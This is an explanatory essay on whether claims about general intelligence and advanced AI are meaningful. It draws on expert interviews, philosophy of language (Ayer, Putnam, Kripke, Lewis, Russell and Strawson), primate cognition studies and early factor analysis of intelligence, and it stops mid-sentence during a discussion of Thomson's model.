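# Are arguments about advanced AI meaningful when general intelligence is not yet well understood?

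## What is the objection, and who has made it?

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones that neither evolution nor an engineer prepared the learner for. Humans are the usual example. Their brains evolved among small bands of foragers, yet people now use them to do algebra, fly aircraft and run central banks. Narrow ability is limited to a particular domain, so a program that plays chess at grandmaster strength may be unable to draft a letter.

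*What is AGI?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a Californian non-profit that studies risks from AI), uses an imaginary machine called Kludge AI to distinguish general intelligence from a collection of separate skills. Engineers build Kludge AI by combining the best existing programs for many tasks, and it ends up superhuman at a few things, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It falls short of general intelligence because it need not be able to take on a more or less arbitrary new problem, or to use in one domain what it learned in another. Its uneven abilities don't disqualify it, since individual people have much the same uneven profile.

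Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, usually at about the human level. Definitions differ, and older texts often use "human-level AI" to mean roughly the same thing. A superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at MIRI, described it more simply in a conversation with James W. Phillips published in the *Spectator*, as a machine that reaches the human level and keeps going until it can invent new science and outwit people. Advanced AI is the loosest of these terms. It covers any AI capable enough to have large effects on the world, whatever people call it and however it works, so a system that only designed new drugs, but did so extremely well, could be advanced and still narrow.

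The objection also depends on the difference between a phenomenon and the mechanism that produces it. Any parent can confirm the phenomenon of toddlers learning to talk, but scientists know much less about the mechanism in the brain that makes it possible. The same is true of general intelligence. Everyone has seen people learn unfamiliar things, but nobody has a finished theory of how they do it. Some critics conclude that talk about machines with general intelligence, or with more of it than people have, has no real content.

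### Researchers who declined the question

MIRI's staff say that one of the objections they hear most often is "AGI is ill-defined, so you can't really say much about it." Some senior AI researchers have said something similar on the record. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote for the web forum LessWrong, began to email researchers questions about the future of AI. AI Impacts, in *Kruel AI Interviews*, counts 37 experts and says the series probably ended in 2012, while Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates it from 2011 to 2013. Kruel first asked for the years by which each expert would give a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Many answered, and among those who gave all three figures, the median years were 2025, 2035 and 2070, according to AI Impacts.

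Three researchers who were asked when human-level AI would arrive, and did not give a year, became the standard examples of this objection because Luke Muehlhauser quoted them in MIRI's 2013 post *What is Intelligence?* Pat Hayes, a past president of AI's main scholarly association, wrote that he did "not accept this (common) notion of 'human-level intelligence' as meaningful." William Uther did not think the term was "well defined", and Alan Bundy did not think the concept was "well formed".

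Kruel published his interviews with Uther and Bundy together in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. Uther wrote his answers in January 2012 or later, since he links to a newspaper article from that month. He objected that the question treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity. He pointed out that machines already beat the best humans at chess and drove cars about as well as people did, but no robot could tidy a child's bedroom. Hayes similarly thought intelligence was too many-sided for anyone to measure on a single scale, the way we measure sea level. Kruel notes that Bundy did not answer the questions directly and began by challenging their assumptions.

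Even so, Hayes and Uther both went on to discuss the subject. Asked how likely a human-level AGI was to modify itself into something vastly superhuman within a few years, Hayes answered zero. A probability of zero means that the thing will not happen, which seems inconsistent with saying that the question's central term has no meaning. He was probably answering the question he thought Kruel meant, but that still assumes Kruel meant something. After calling the question poorly specified, Uther wrote that machines smarter than humans would make progress faster than humans do, though not massively faster in the short term. He also found a question about "automated science" much clearer than one about human-level AGI.

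Uther's preference suggests that much of the trouble lay in the wording. A reader had told Kruel, in the comments on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, that the phrase "human-level intelligence" was "systematically causing trouble". The later questionnaire, reproduced in *Interview series on risks from AI*, replaces the phrase with a description of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Three people answered an early version of the new question. Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall gave years straight away, both with 2030 as the even-odds date, although Wang felt he had to explain what he took "roughly as good as humans" to mean. Paul Cohen gave no years, partly because he doubted that anyone wanted a fully autonomous machine scientist. The evidence is only a handful of emails, and different people answered the different versions, so it supports no more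 than a suspicion that the wording was at fault.

### The objection since then

Mike Loukides made the case again a decade later in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2022), when the first large language models were attracting attention. He asked why anyone discusses AGI when nobody can define "intelligence" adequately. People call sheepdogs and parrots intelligent for different abilities, and no common scale relates the two. He concluded that intelligence is always specific to an application, and that engineers would lose little if they dropped the general notion and wrote a definition for each project.

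The 2026 versions of the objection are more technical. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contends that "human-level intelligence" does not define a mathematically meaningful predicate, meaning a property that a system definitely has or lacks. Human abilities vary enormously with education, culture and available tools. Nobody has fixed which tasks count, how to combine scores on them, or how much time and equipment the human and the system may each use. Without those choices, the paper argues, the statement that a system performs at human level has no definite point of reference, and the phrase amounts to a "sociological comparison". This criticism of the phrase seems right, but it does not show that such comparisons are meaningless, since many sociological comparisons are true.

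*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a different objection. It argues that human abilities cover only a small part of what a mind might do, so a standard based on humans is not general. The paper anticipates the reply that this is a dispute over words, and answers that a bad term can give researchers too narrow an idea of their field's goal.

Most of these critics object to a label, and they don't claim that nothing sensible can be said without it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that "AGI" has no single shared and stable referent, and that the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not under another. People can therefore dispute whether AGI has already arrived even when they agree about what the system does. He adds that research on how AI systems behave, and on the risks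 they pose, proceeds without the label. The sweeping form of the objection, that no argument about advanced AI is worth having, seems to be more common in conversation than in print.

### Five claims inside the objection

Many arguments about superintelligence start from something like the claim that "a machine better at AI research than the best human researchers would speed up the improvement of AI." Uther granted something close to this in the middle of his complaints. The claim contains neither the word "general" nor the word "intelligence". A critic who dismisses it has to say what is wrong with it, and there are at least five quite different answers.

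A critic may say that statements of this kind are neither true nor false, whatever anyone later discovers. Taken literally, Hayes's refusal to accept the notion as "meaningful" amounts to this objection. But if the example claim has no truth-value, neither does the sceptic's reply, "no, it would not speed anything up". Someone can also deny that these statements have truth-values without objecting to their terms. On a view many readers have found in Aristotle, a prediction about an open future is not yet true or false, however clear, well grounded and useful its terms.

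Or the critic may say that "general intelligence" refers to nothing, as Loukides comes close to doing. Aguilera Briones makes the milder complaint that the term has no one *shared* referent, which may mean that it has too many candidates. Even a term that refers to nothing can be useful. No actual household is "the average British household", yet statisticians make true and exact statements about it, and planners use them to predict how many homes a town will need. To reject the example claim on these grounds, a critic would have to hold that "better at AI research" refers to no ability, perhaps because it covers only a collection of separate skills, such as writing code and choosing experiments.

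Some people have a different worry, that "intelligence" explains nothing. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, for the view that AGI is "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere". A term used only to sell products doesn't explain anything. People with this worry can still accept that statements about intelligence are true, exact and easy to check. "She won the race because she was the fastest" can be all three, and "fastest" describes a real fact about the runner, but the sentence doesn't explain why she won. The example claim has the same problem if "better at AI research" means only "improves AI faster", because it is then true by definition and gives no information about machines.

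The objection that these arguments rely on a vague word is more about their inferences than their individual statements. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), much of the confusion about AGI arises because people use different definitions without saying so. This is a nuisance in conversation, but it becomes a fallacy when one speaker changes definitions between premise and conclusion. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller and a co-author raise this kind of objection to what they call the standard argument that AI endangers humanity. One premise is that AI may reach superintelligent levels at which humans lose control, and the other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the premise about losing control requires general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on one's goals. The premise about goals requires intelligence to be only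 skill at finding means to an end and, if so, no single sense of "intelligence" works for both premises.

Someone can make that charge and still think that intelligence is real. Wealth is real too, it helps explain how people live, and billionaires clearly have it, but a speaker still cheats by counting every millionaire as rich in one sentence and only billionaires in the next. In the example claim, the meaning of "better" can shift in the same way. A machine might be better because it runs routine experiments faster and more cheaply, which is easy to believe, but a reader may take the conclusion to require a machine with better ideas.

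The last possibility is that the statements may be true but nobody can know. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Thought Economics' *Making AI Safe* that AGI could be a year away or a hundred years, and that "nobody really knows". Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, gives a reason to be suspicious of those who claim to know, noting that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, encouraged by the "fuzziness of core theoretical assumptions". Neither point concerns whether the statements are meaningful. Whether Julius Caesar ate an egg on the morning of his death is a clear question with a true answer, though no historian is ever likely to find it. On this view the example claim is also true or false, but nobody can tell which from evidence about today's machines. Barrett's admission is narrower, because it concerns when AGI will arrive, and the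 example claim gives no date.

A critic who says that nobody can know whether a statement is true grants that it may be true, and so cannot also claim that it is neither true nor false. No consistent version of the objection can therefore make all five claims about the same statement.

### What engineers understand in late 2026

Critics who say that nobody knows how intelligence works often mean machines as well as minds. They are partly right about machines, though engineers know in detail how to train a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and computes the error as a single number, called the loss. The software then uses calculus to find the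 direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes that change. In its simplest form, each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to every parameter, and η sets the size of the step. After many such steps, further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve.

Nobody chooses the final values of a model's parameters. An engineer can print all of them and still be unable to say why the model answers one question well and a similar one badly. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model works from its parameters and internal activity, have explained parts of some models, but they have no full account of a leading one.

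The largest gap concerns generalisation, which is success on cases absent from the training data. Classical statistical theory guarantees good results on new cases only when a model has limited capacity to fit arbitrary data. Large neural networks exceed that limit, since they can memorise pictures with randomly assigned labels. Yet networks of the same size do well on new pictures when trained on correct labels. Theorists have proposed several partial explanations, but no accepted theory explains why trained models generalise as they do or predicts which abilities a given training run will produce.

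*Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode with Nate Soares, raises the question of whether anyone can truly predict the behaviour of entities that people have "grown" rather than "crafted". Not knowing how a model works is different from not knowing what general intelligence is, though the objection often treats the two as one. Two engineers could fully understand a model's mechanism and still disagree over whether to call it generally intelligent, or agree on a definition without learning anything about why the model works.

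## Can a claim be true or false when nobody knows how the thing works?

People made true statements about hearts and tides long before anyone could explain how either worked, so a critic who says that statements about general intelligence are neither true nor false needs a reason to treat it differently. The best reason comes from a theory of meaning on which a word applies to whatever meets the condition that speakers attach to it. English speakers attach the condition of being an unmarried man to "bachelor", so "Tom is a bachelor" is true if Tom is an unmarried man and false if he isn't. Now suppose someone says that her car has a lot of glim, but can't say what a car would need in order to have it. Nobody can call her mistaken, because she hasn't yet said anything about the car that could be true or false.

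The critic thinks "general intelligence" is closer to "glim" than to "bachelor", because speakers can give examples of it but cannot state the condition that an unfamiliar case, such as a machine, would have to meet. If there is such a condition, it presumably concerns how general intelligence works, which nobody knows.

### The verification principle

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna between the wars, turned this kind of suspicion into a test. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) gives the version English readers know best. Ayer held that a sentence states a fact, for a given person, only if that person knows what observations would lead them to accept it as true or reject it as false. He exempted tautologies, which are true because of what their words mean. Any other sentence that fails the test, he thought, is neither true nor false, even if it is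 grammatical. He rejected F. H. Bradley's remark that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress" because he could think of no observation that would count for or against it. According to *Logical Positivism*, Rudolf Carnap, another positivist, rejected a more scientific-sounding claim, that there is a "levitational force".

Ayer's principle requires only that observation could settle a statement in principle, so it doesn't support a critic who compares general intelligence to the levitational force. When Ayer wrote, no rocket could take anyone to the far side of the moon, but he counted the statement that there are mountains there as meaningful because he knew what a visitor would have to see. The example claim, that a machine better at AI research than the best human researchers would speed up the improvement of AI, meets the same requirement. If engineers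 built such a machine, they could compare how fast AI improved with and without it. They would have to agree on a measure of improvement, but they wouldn't need to know how the machine worked.

In its strict form, the principle also excludes the laws of nature. It counts a statement as meaningful only if observations could prove it conclusively, and no finite number of observations can prove that arsenic is poisonous or that bodies expand when heated, because such laws cover infinitely many cases. Some of Ayer's fellow positivists were prepared to call these laws an important kind of nonsense, but Ayer thought this only hid the problem. He therefore adopted a weaker test, under which a statement is meaningful if it and some other premises together imply an observation that those other premises do not imply alone.

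Every statement passes the weaker test. Any statement S, including Bradley's remark, implies that this cup is white when combined with the premise "if S, then this cup is white", and that premise doesn't imply it alone. Ayer admitted the problem in his second edition in 1946 and added restrictions. Three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that, on modest assumptions, for any statement, either it or its negation still passed the revised test. Philosophers have never agreed on a version that the laws of physics pass and remarks like Bradley's fail.

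The principle also fails its own test. No observation seems to bear on whether meaning requires observation, and the principle doesn't look like a tautology, since people who understand it deny it. Ayer promised to demonstrate the principle, and argued that every factual statement is an empirical hypothesis, that such hypotheses serve to predict experience, and that a statement irrelevant to experience therefore has no factual content. But anyone who doubts the principle already doubts that every factual statement is an empirical hypothesis. A defender can instead offer the principle as a recommendation about how to use the word "meaningful". Then a critic who calls statements about AI meaningless is only recommending that people stop calling them meaningful.

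Karl Popper proposed that a scientific hypothesis must be open to refutation. Ayer took this as a rival test of meaning and rejected it because nobody can refute a hypothesis conclusively, since it is always possible to blame some other assumption. Popper replied that he was separating science from everything else, not meaning from nonsense, and that an unscientific statement could be meaningful and even true. The statement "there is a white raven somewhere" shows why he had to keep the two questions apart. No failed search could refute it, however long, but a single white raven would refute its denial, "no raven is white". If irrefutable statements were meaningless, the first statement would be meaningless even though its denial was meaningful. Popper also pointed out that atomism began as untestable speculation and became testable many centuries later. If a claim about superintelligence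 is untestable today, that is a reason not to count it as science yet, but the claim may still be true.

### What "water" named in 1750

Even if the verification principle is false, words might still apply to things only through conditions in speakers' heads. Around 1970, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam attacked that view directly for words that name natural kinds (substances and species such as water, gold and tigers).

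In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) asked readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except for the liquid in its lakes and taps. That liquid behaves like water in ordinary conditions but has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and an Englishman and his exact double on Twin Earth would have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water". But Putnam argued that the Englishman's word referred to H2O and his double's to XYZ. If a spaceship had brought the Englishman a glass of XYZ and he had called it water, he would have been wrong, though nobody alive could have corrected him. New Statesman (2025) credits Henry Cavendish with discovering the composition of water later in the 18th century, but people had been making true and false claims about H2O for as long as they had had a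 word for it.

Putnam (1975) sets out the reasoning behind this verdict most fully in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. A speaker points at a glass and says "this liquid is water". She assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people have called water before, and she intends the word to cover that liquid everywhere and nothing else. Scientists have to find out what makes two samples the same liquid, which may take a very long time. What the word names therefore depends on the samples and on facts about the world that the speaker doesn't have to know. If her assumption is false, for example because the glass contains gin, she doesn't intend the definition to count, and speakers settle what they meant in some other way.

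Putnam argued that people in the past could be wrong about what was gold even when their own tests couldn't show it. He imagined a piece of metal that passed every test for gold in Archimedes' day, though a modern chemist could show that it was something else. If "gold" then meant only "whatever passes our tests", Archimedes would have been right to call the metal gold. But Putnam imagined Archimedes watching further experiments, in which the metal might separate into two when melted, or vaporise at an unexpected temperature. Archimedes could see, without any modern chemistry, that it behaved unlike the rest of what he called gold, and he would begin to suspect that it wasn't gold. He would have had no reason to suspect this if he had meant only "passes our tests". Putnam conceded that nobody can be certain what ancient Greeks intended by their words, but he thought there was no serious doubt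 about modern speakers.

Kripke reached much the same view in lectures he gave in January 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*. He considered cases in which everybody's description of a thing is wrong. If a trick of the atmosphere around the mines had made blue gold look yellow, the newspapers would announce that gold was blue, not that there was no gold. Similarly, people can use "tiger" for a species before anyone has examined a tiger's insides. Kripke also warned that speakers may be wrong to suppose that a word picks out a single kind, which matters for intelligence. If the animals called tigers turned out to be two unrelated groups, there would be two kinds of tiger.

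Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. He called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour. There are no experts of that sort on general intelligence, but a word can refer to something without them. In 1750 nobody knew the composition of water, yet the word "water" already referred to H2O.

### The forest-fire reply

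Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the critic much more briefly in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry of combustion. Similarly, they argue, machines that covered the Earth with their own infrastructure would kill everyone whether or not anyone had defined "intelligence". They also point out that humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years, while chimpanzees won none. Something about human brains explains the difference, and they suggest using "intelligence" as a label for that observed phenomenon, which people do not yet understand well.

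They are right that a cause can act without waiting for a theory of it. But the comparison works only if there is a cause for the word to name. "If you are under a curse, it doesn't matter whether you understand how curses work" has the same form, and it frightens only people who already believe in curses. The reply depends on an assumption in Putnam's argument, that the speaker's samples share a nature. The feats people cite as intelligence would have to come from something in common, as the samples of water did. The Nobel count is good evidence that humans and chimpanzees differ in some way that matters, but much weaker evidence that they differ in one thing. Whether they do is a question for psychologists and AI researchers, and reflecting on the word can't settle it.

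Even the word "fire" once covered both burning wood and the Sun, which shines by nuclear fusion and isn't burning. That mistake didn't make it false to say that a forest was on fire. Most of the things people called fire were burning, and people later stopped calling the Sun a fire.

At the end of the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose using "intelligence" to refer to capabilities, whatever internal processes produce them. "Water" doesn't work like that. XYZ does everything at the tap that water does, but it isn't water because it has the wrong inner structure. Suppose a machine did world-class science by a process quite unlike human thought. It would be intelligent if the word refers to a capability, but would only seem intelligent if the word works like "water". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the machine's effect on the world would be enormous in either case. That seems right,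 and the example claim is already about a capability. But their reply leaves open how a word can refer to something by what it does when nobody can say what it is.

### A definition with a blank in it

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, found a way to state a theory without its new words. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) turned this into a way to define those words. His *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) illustrates the method with a detective in a country house, who tells the company that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they can follow the story because the detective describes what the three did in words they already know. If they later learn that Plum, Peacock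 and Mustard did all those things, and that nobody else did, they have to conclude that X was Plum, Y was Peacock and Z was Mustard.

The same procedure works for any theory that introduces a new term. Write the theory as a single sentence, T(t, o), in which t is the new term and o stands for all the words that people understood beforehand. Then replace t with a variable and claim only that something or other satisfies the result:

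∃x T(x, o)

This reads "there is an x such that T(x, o)", and philosophers call it the theory's Ramsey sentence. The unfamiliar term has gone, but everything that the theory implied in the old vocabulary still follows. The term can now come back with a definition:

t = the x such that T(x, o)

Theories usually contain mistakes, so often nothing fits a theory exactly. Lewis therefore lets t name whatever fits best, as long as it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well. If the detective says Y was in the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, he has still identified the murderers.

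For general intelligence, T might be "general intelligence is whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, learn physics, law and sailing". The old words are "humans", "chimpanzees", "learn", "physics", "law" and "sailing", and people can use all of them without a theory of the mind. The Ramsey sentence is "there is something that lets humans, but not chimpanzees, learn physics, law and sailing". This sentence is true or false, and most people would say it is true. General intelligence is then whatever that something is, and neuroscientists can look for it, much as the company looked for X.

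A definition this short may fit too many things. Language fits quite well, since it is hard to teach law to a creature that has no language. The human habit of building on what earlier generations learned also fits, because nobody raised alone would come up with contract law. So does a general capacity to learn. If two candidates fit equally well, Lewis thinks the term names neither, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. Someone could add clauses to T, for example that general intelligence belongs to an individual brain, or that it works on problems no earlier human has met. As Lewis noted, a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing.

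Also, nothing seems to determine which assumptions belong in T and which are ordinary beliefs about the thing being defined. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, calls this the main puzzle about such definitions. Hayes and Uther, for example, objected that intelligence does not lie on a single scale. If T includes the assumption of a single scale, and they are right, there may be no such thing as general intelligence. If T leaves that assumption out, their objection is only a claim about what general intelligence is like.

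The definition can also use an idea from Kripke. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* mentions that the defining theory can include a clause about what caused people to use the word. One could add to T that general intelligence produced the feats that led people to talk about intelligence. This would rule out candidates that fit the rest of the description but had no part in those feats.

If nothing comes close to fitting T, the Ramsey sentence is false and the term names nothing, but the term still means something. Lewis compared such terms to "the moon of Venus" and "Santa Claus", which name nothing, although everyone knows what would have to exist for them to name something. "Glim" lacks even that kind of meaning, because its inventor never supplied a T.

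### Neptune, Vulcan and phlogiston

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier had in effect written down a T, and Neptune fitted it, though not exactly, since he had put the planet about a fifth too far from the Sun. His claim that a planet beyond Uranus was disturbing its orbit was already true that summer, before anyone had recognised the planet. Nobody then knew how gravity worked either; Newton had given a law for it but declined to guess at the cause.

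Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun was shifting by 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that something was circling inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier calculated an orbit of about twenty days for a new planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades but never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for Mercury's extra motion without another planet.

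Le Verrier used the same method to predict Neptune in 1846 and Vulcan in 1859, and he understood what a planet was equally well both times. Astronomers could find out which name referred to a real planet only by looking, not by analyzing the names.

Many 18th-century chemists believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier showed that they take up oxygen instead. Unlike the supposed planet Vulcan, phlogiston did not even belong to a familiar kind of thing. According to *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, nothing comes close to fitting phlogiston theory, so the claim "there is no such thing as phlogiston" is true.

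The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that what a scientific term refers to can depend on the occasion. Joseph Priestley had made a gas by heating a red compound of mercury, and he called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with its phlogiston removed. The gas was oxygen. In Kitcher's view, the phrase referred to nothing when Priestley used it for whatever was left once the phlogiston had gone. When he reported that he had breathed the gas and his chest felt light for a while afterwards, though, the phrase referred to oxygen and his report could be true. If "general intelligence" turned out to be as empty as "phlogiston", theories about it would be undermined. But a technician who said that "the general intelligence in the basement has stopped responding" could still be talking about a particular machine, and could be right.

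### False, or neither true nor false?

Some sentences have no such rescue. Bertrand Russell and P. F. Strawson disagreed about what to say of them, and their disagreement decides how much the critic can get from an empty name. Russell's example, from 1905, was "the present King of France is bald". He took it to claim that there is at least one King of France, that there is at most one, and that whoever is king is bald. With K for "is King of France" and B for "is bald", that is

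∃x (K(x) ∧ ∀y (K(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x))

Russell held that "The present King of France is bald" is false because it asserts that France has a king, and France has none. Strawson replied in 1950 that a person who says this takes the king's existence for granted without asserting it, so if there is no king, the question of whether the remark is true or false doesn't arise. By the same reasoning, "Vulcan goes round the Sun in twenty days" is false if Russell is right and neither true nor false if Strawson is, because the planet Vulcan doesn't exist.

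The dispute is still open. Lewis adopted a logic in which simple sentences containing names that refer to nothing are either true or false. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke raises but does not answer the question of whether "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which uses two old names for Venus, would have been true, false or neither if Venus had never existed.

Suppose "general intelligence" refers to nothing, and somebody predicts that machines will have it by 2035. On Russell's view the prediction is false, so the critic can call it wrong but can no longer say it had no truth-value. Only Strawson's view makes it neither true nor false, and Strawson later restricted that view. In 1964 he agreed that if someone asks who visited the exhibition yesterday and is told that the King of France did, the answer seems plainly false.

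The example claim is in less danger than the prediction because it doesn't use the term "general intelligence". It is about any machine that meets a description, just as "a bridge made of ice would melt in July" is about any bridge made of ice. That sentence is true even if nobody ever builds such a bridge.

### Is intelligence like water?

Kripke and Putnam built their account around substances and species, whose members share an inner structure. Clocks can run on a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water, and they are all clocks because of what they do. Philosophers call a category defined this way a functional kind, and intelligence may well be one. Lewis noted that different states might play the same mental role in different species, and the point applies to machines too. A definition can allow for this by saying that a thing has general intelligence if it has any mechanism that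 plays the role.

If intelligence is defined by what it does, as a clock is, then it differs from water, but the difference doesn't help the critic. People who know what clocks do can recognize one without opening it, so ignorance of the mechanism matters even less than it did for water. But findings about one mechanism may not apply to another. Pendulum clocks can run slow in summer because heat lengthens the rod, and nobody should expect a quartz watch to lose time for that reason. What psychologists know about human intelligence may apply just as poorly to machines.

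A harder objection is that anything a person points at belongs to many kinds at once. Someone who points at a woman solving an equation and says "that is general intelligence" is also pointing at a primate, a language user, a product of schooling and a conscious being. A footnote in *Naming and Necessity* discusses Peter Geach's view that a person who names something by pointing must also say what sort of thing it is, as in "that *man*", or nobody can tell whether the name belongs to the man or to his nose. Philosophers now call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to mean the sample *as* one thing or another. With water, the phrase "same liquid" makes clear which kind the speaker means. Nobody has an equally good phrase for intelligence, since "same ability" doesn't specify which ability.

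The contrast with chimpanzees shows that the speaker doesn't mean being a primate, and it may rule out consciousness too. But it doesn't settle whether the speaker means a general capacity to learn, language, or the habit of passing knowledge on. A fuller description would settle this, but someone has to choose the description, so we face Papineau's puzzle again. The answer may depend partly on our purposes. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) wrote that he would translate Twin Earth's "water" as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. Likewise, a neuroscientist and an employer could have good reasons to answer differently when asked whether a machine has the same ability as a person.

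If the speaker's intentions, the samples and the purpose still leave several things the word could refer to, the word is vague, and a sentence using it may be true if it refers to one of them and false if it refers to another. Learning the mechanism wouldn't necessarily remove that vagueness. Knowing exactly how the woman's brain solved the equation would not tell anyone which of her many properties the speaker meant.

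A statement can be true or false even when nobody knows how the thing it describes works. In 1750 nobody knew what water was made of, but statements about it were still true or false. If Strawson was right, a statement might lack a truth-value when its subject term refers to nothing, as "Vulcan" did in 1859, even though every astronomer knew what a planet was. A critic who wants to make this objection to claims about general intelligence has to show that nothing fits the term, and our ignorance of how general intelligence works doesn't show that.

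## Does "general intelligence" name one real thing?

"General intelligence" could refer to one thing, to nothing, or to the combined result of many things, as "the British climate" does. That climate is real enough to determine what farmers can grow, though it results from ocean currents, prevailing winds, latitude and much else. We can find out which of these is true of general intelligence by looking at how abilities go together in humans compared with other animals, in different people, and in different AI models.

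### Humans and other apes

A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Yudkowsky and Soares give this example in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another web page accompanying their book.

Natural selection can build an instinct for a particular task only if an animal's ancestors faced that task for many generations, as beavers' ancestors faced streams. Human ancestors didn't draft contracts or design submarines, so people can't have a separate inborn ability for each. Yudkowsky infers that very different activities must require some of the same mental work. For example, a ship's captain and a blacksmith both have to correct their movements as they go and divide a long job into stages. A brain that got better at these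 two skills would get better at both trades, even though the trades would have seemed to an ancient Greek to need quite separate kinds of knowledge.

Yudkowsky thinks several evolutionary changes together made people better at learning almost anything. In his account, human brains grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, gained an unknown number of new mental procedures, and improved some old ones. His argument allows for any number of causes, as long as they are shared between activities.

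The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a rival account in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He thinks people are good at copying each other but not especially good at solving unfamiliar problems alone. Copying lets each generation start with the techniques accumulated by all the earlier ones. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the local Yandruwandha people had plenty to eat. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone, and they had learned from the Yandruwandha to make flour from a fern called nardoo, but they seem to have missed the steps that make it safe.

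Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two plates held more. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of these right. Other tests were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution that an adult had just demonstrated. The children got about 74 per cent of these right, and the apes about half that. If the children simply had greater general intelligence, they should have done better on both kinds of test.

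The result counts against the idea that humans start life with an all-purpose advantage, but it doesn't show where the adult advantage comes from. Two-year-olds are still developing, and many of the apes were older. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning too, perhaps because of what other people have taught them or because human brains mature slowly. But copying can't fully explain the advantage, since somebody first had to work out how to prepare nardoo, even if it took many people and a good deal of luck.

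On both accounts, something in human brains that other apes lack helps with sailing, law and physics alike. Families have raised chimpanzees at home among people, books and tools, and none of the animals learned to do any of these things. The dispute is over whether the main difference is a capacity to work things out, a capacity to learn from others, or some mixture, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

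### Why test scores rise together

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean something rather different. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Their marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the two sets of marks rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they have no such connection. Later psychologists found the same pattern across almost all mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between two such tests as about 0.45 to 0.50.

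Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that every test draws partly on one hidden quantity, which he called g. In modern notation, a person's score on test j is

xⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

where λⱼ, called the loading, is how strongly the test depends on g, and eⱼ is everything peculiar to that test. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the peculiar parts are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between tests j and k is λⱼ × λₖ. Two tests with loadings of 0.7 would therefore have a correlation of 0.49, about what psychologists find. Factor analysis, the statistical technique that grew out of Spearman's work, starts from a table of correlations and looks for the hidden quantities that would best reproduce it. In people, the largest factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores.

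Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any general factor. Suppose the mind contains thousands of small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Scores on two tests will then rise together because the selections overlap. Shopping baskets work the same way. If two people each fill a large basket at random from the same list of groceries, the shops where one basket is expensive will tend to be those where the other is, even if no shop is expensive in general. If test j uses a fraction pⱼ of the elements, the expected correlation between tests j and k is

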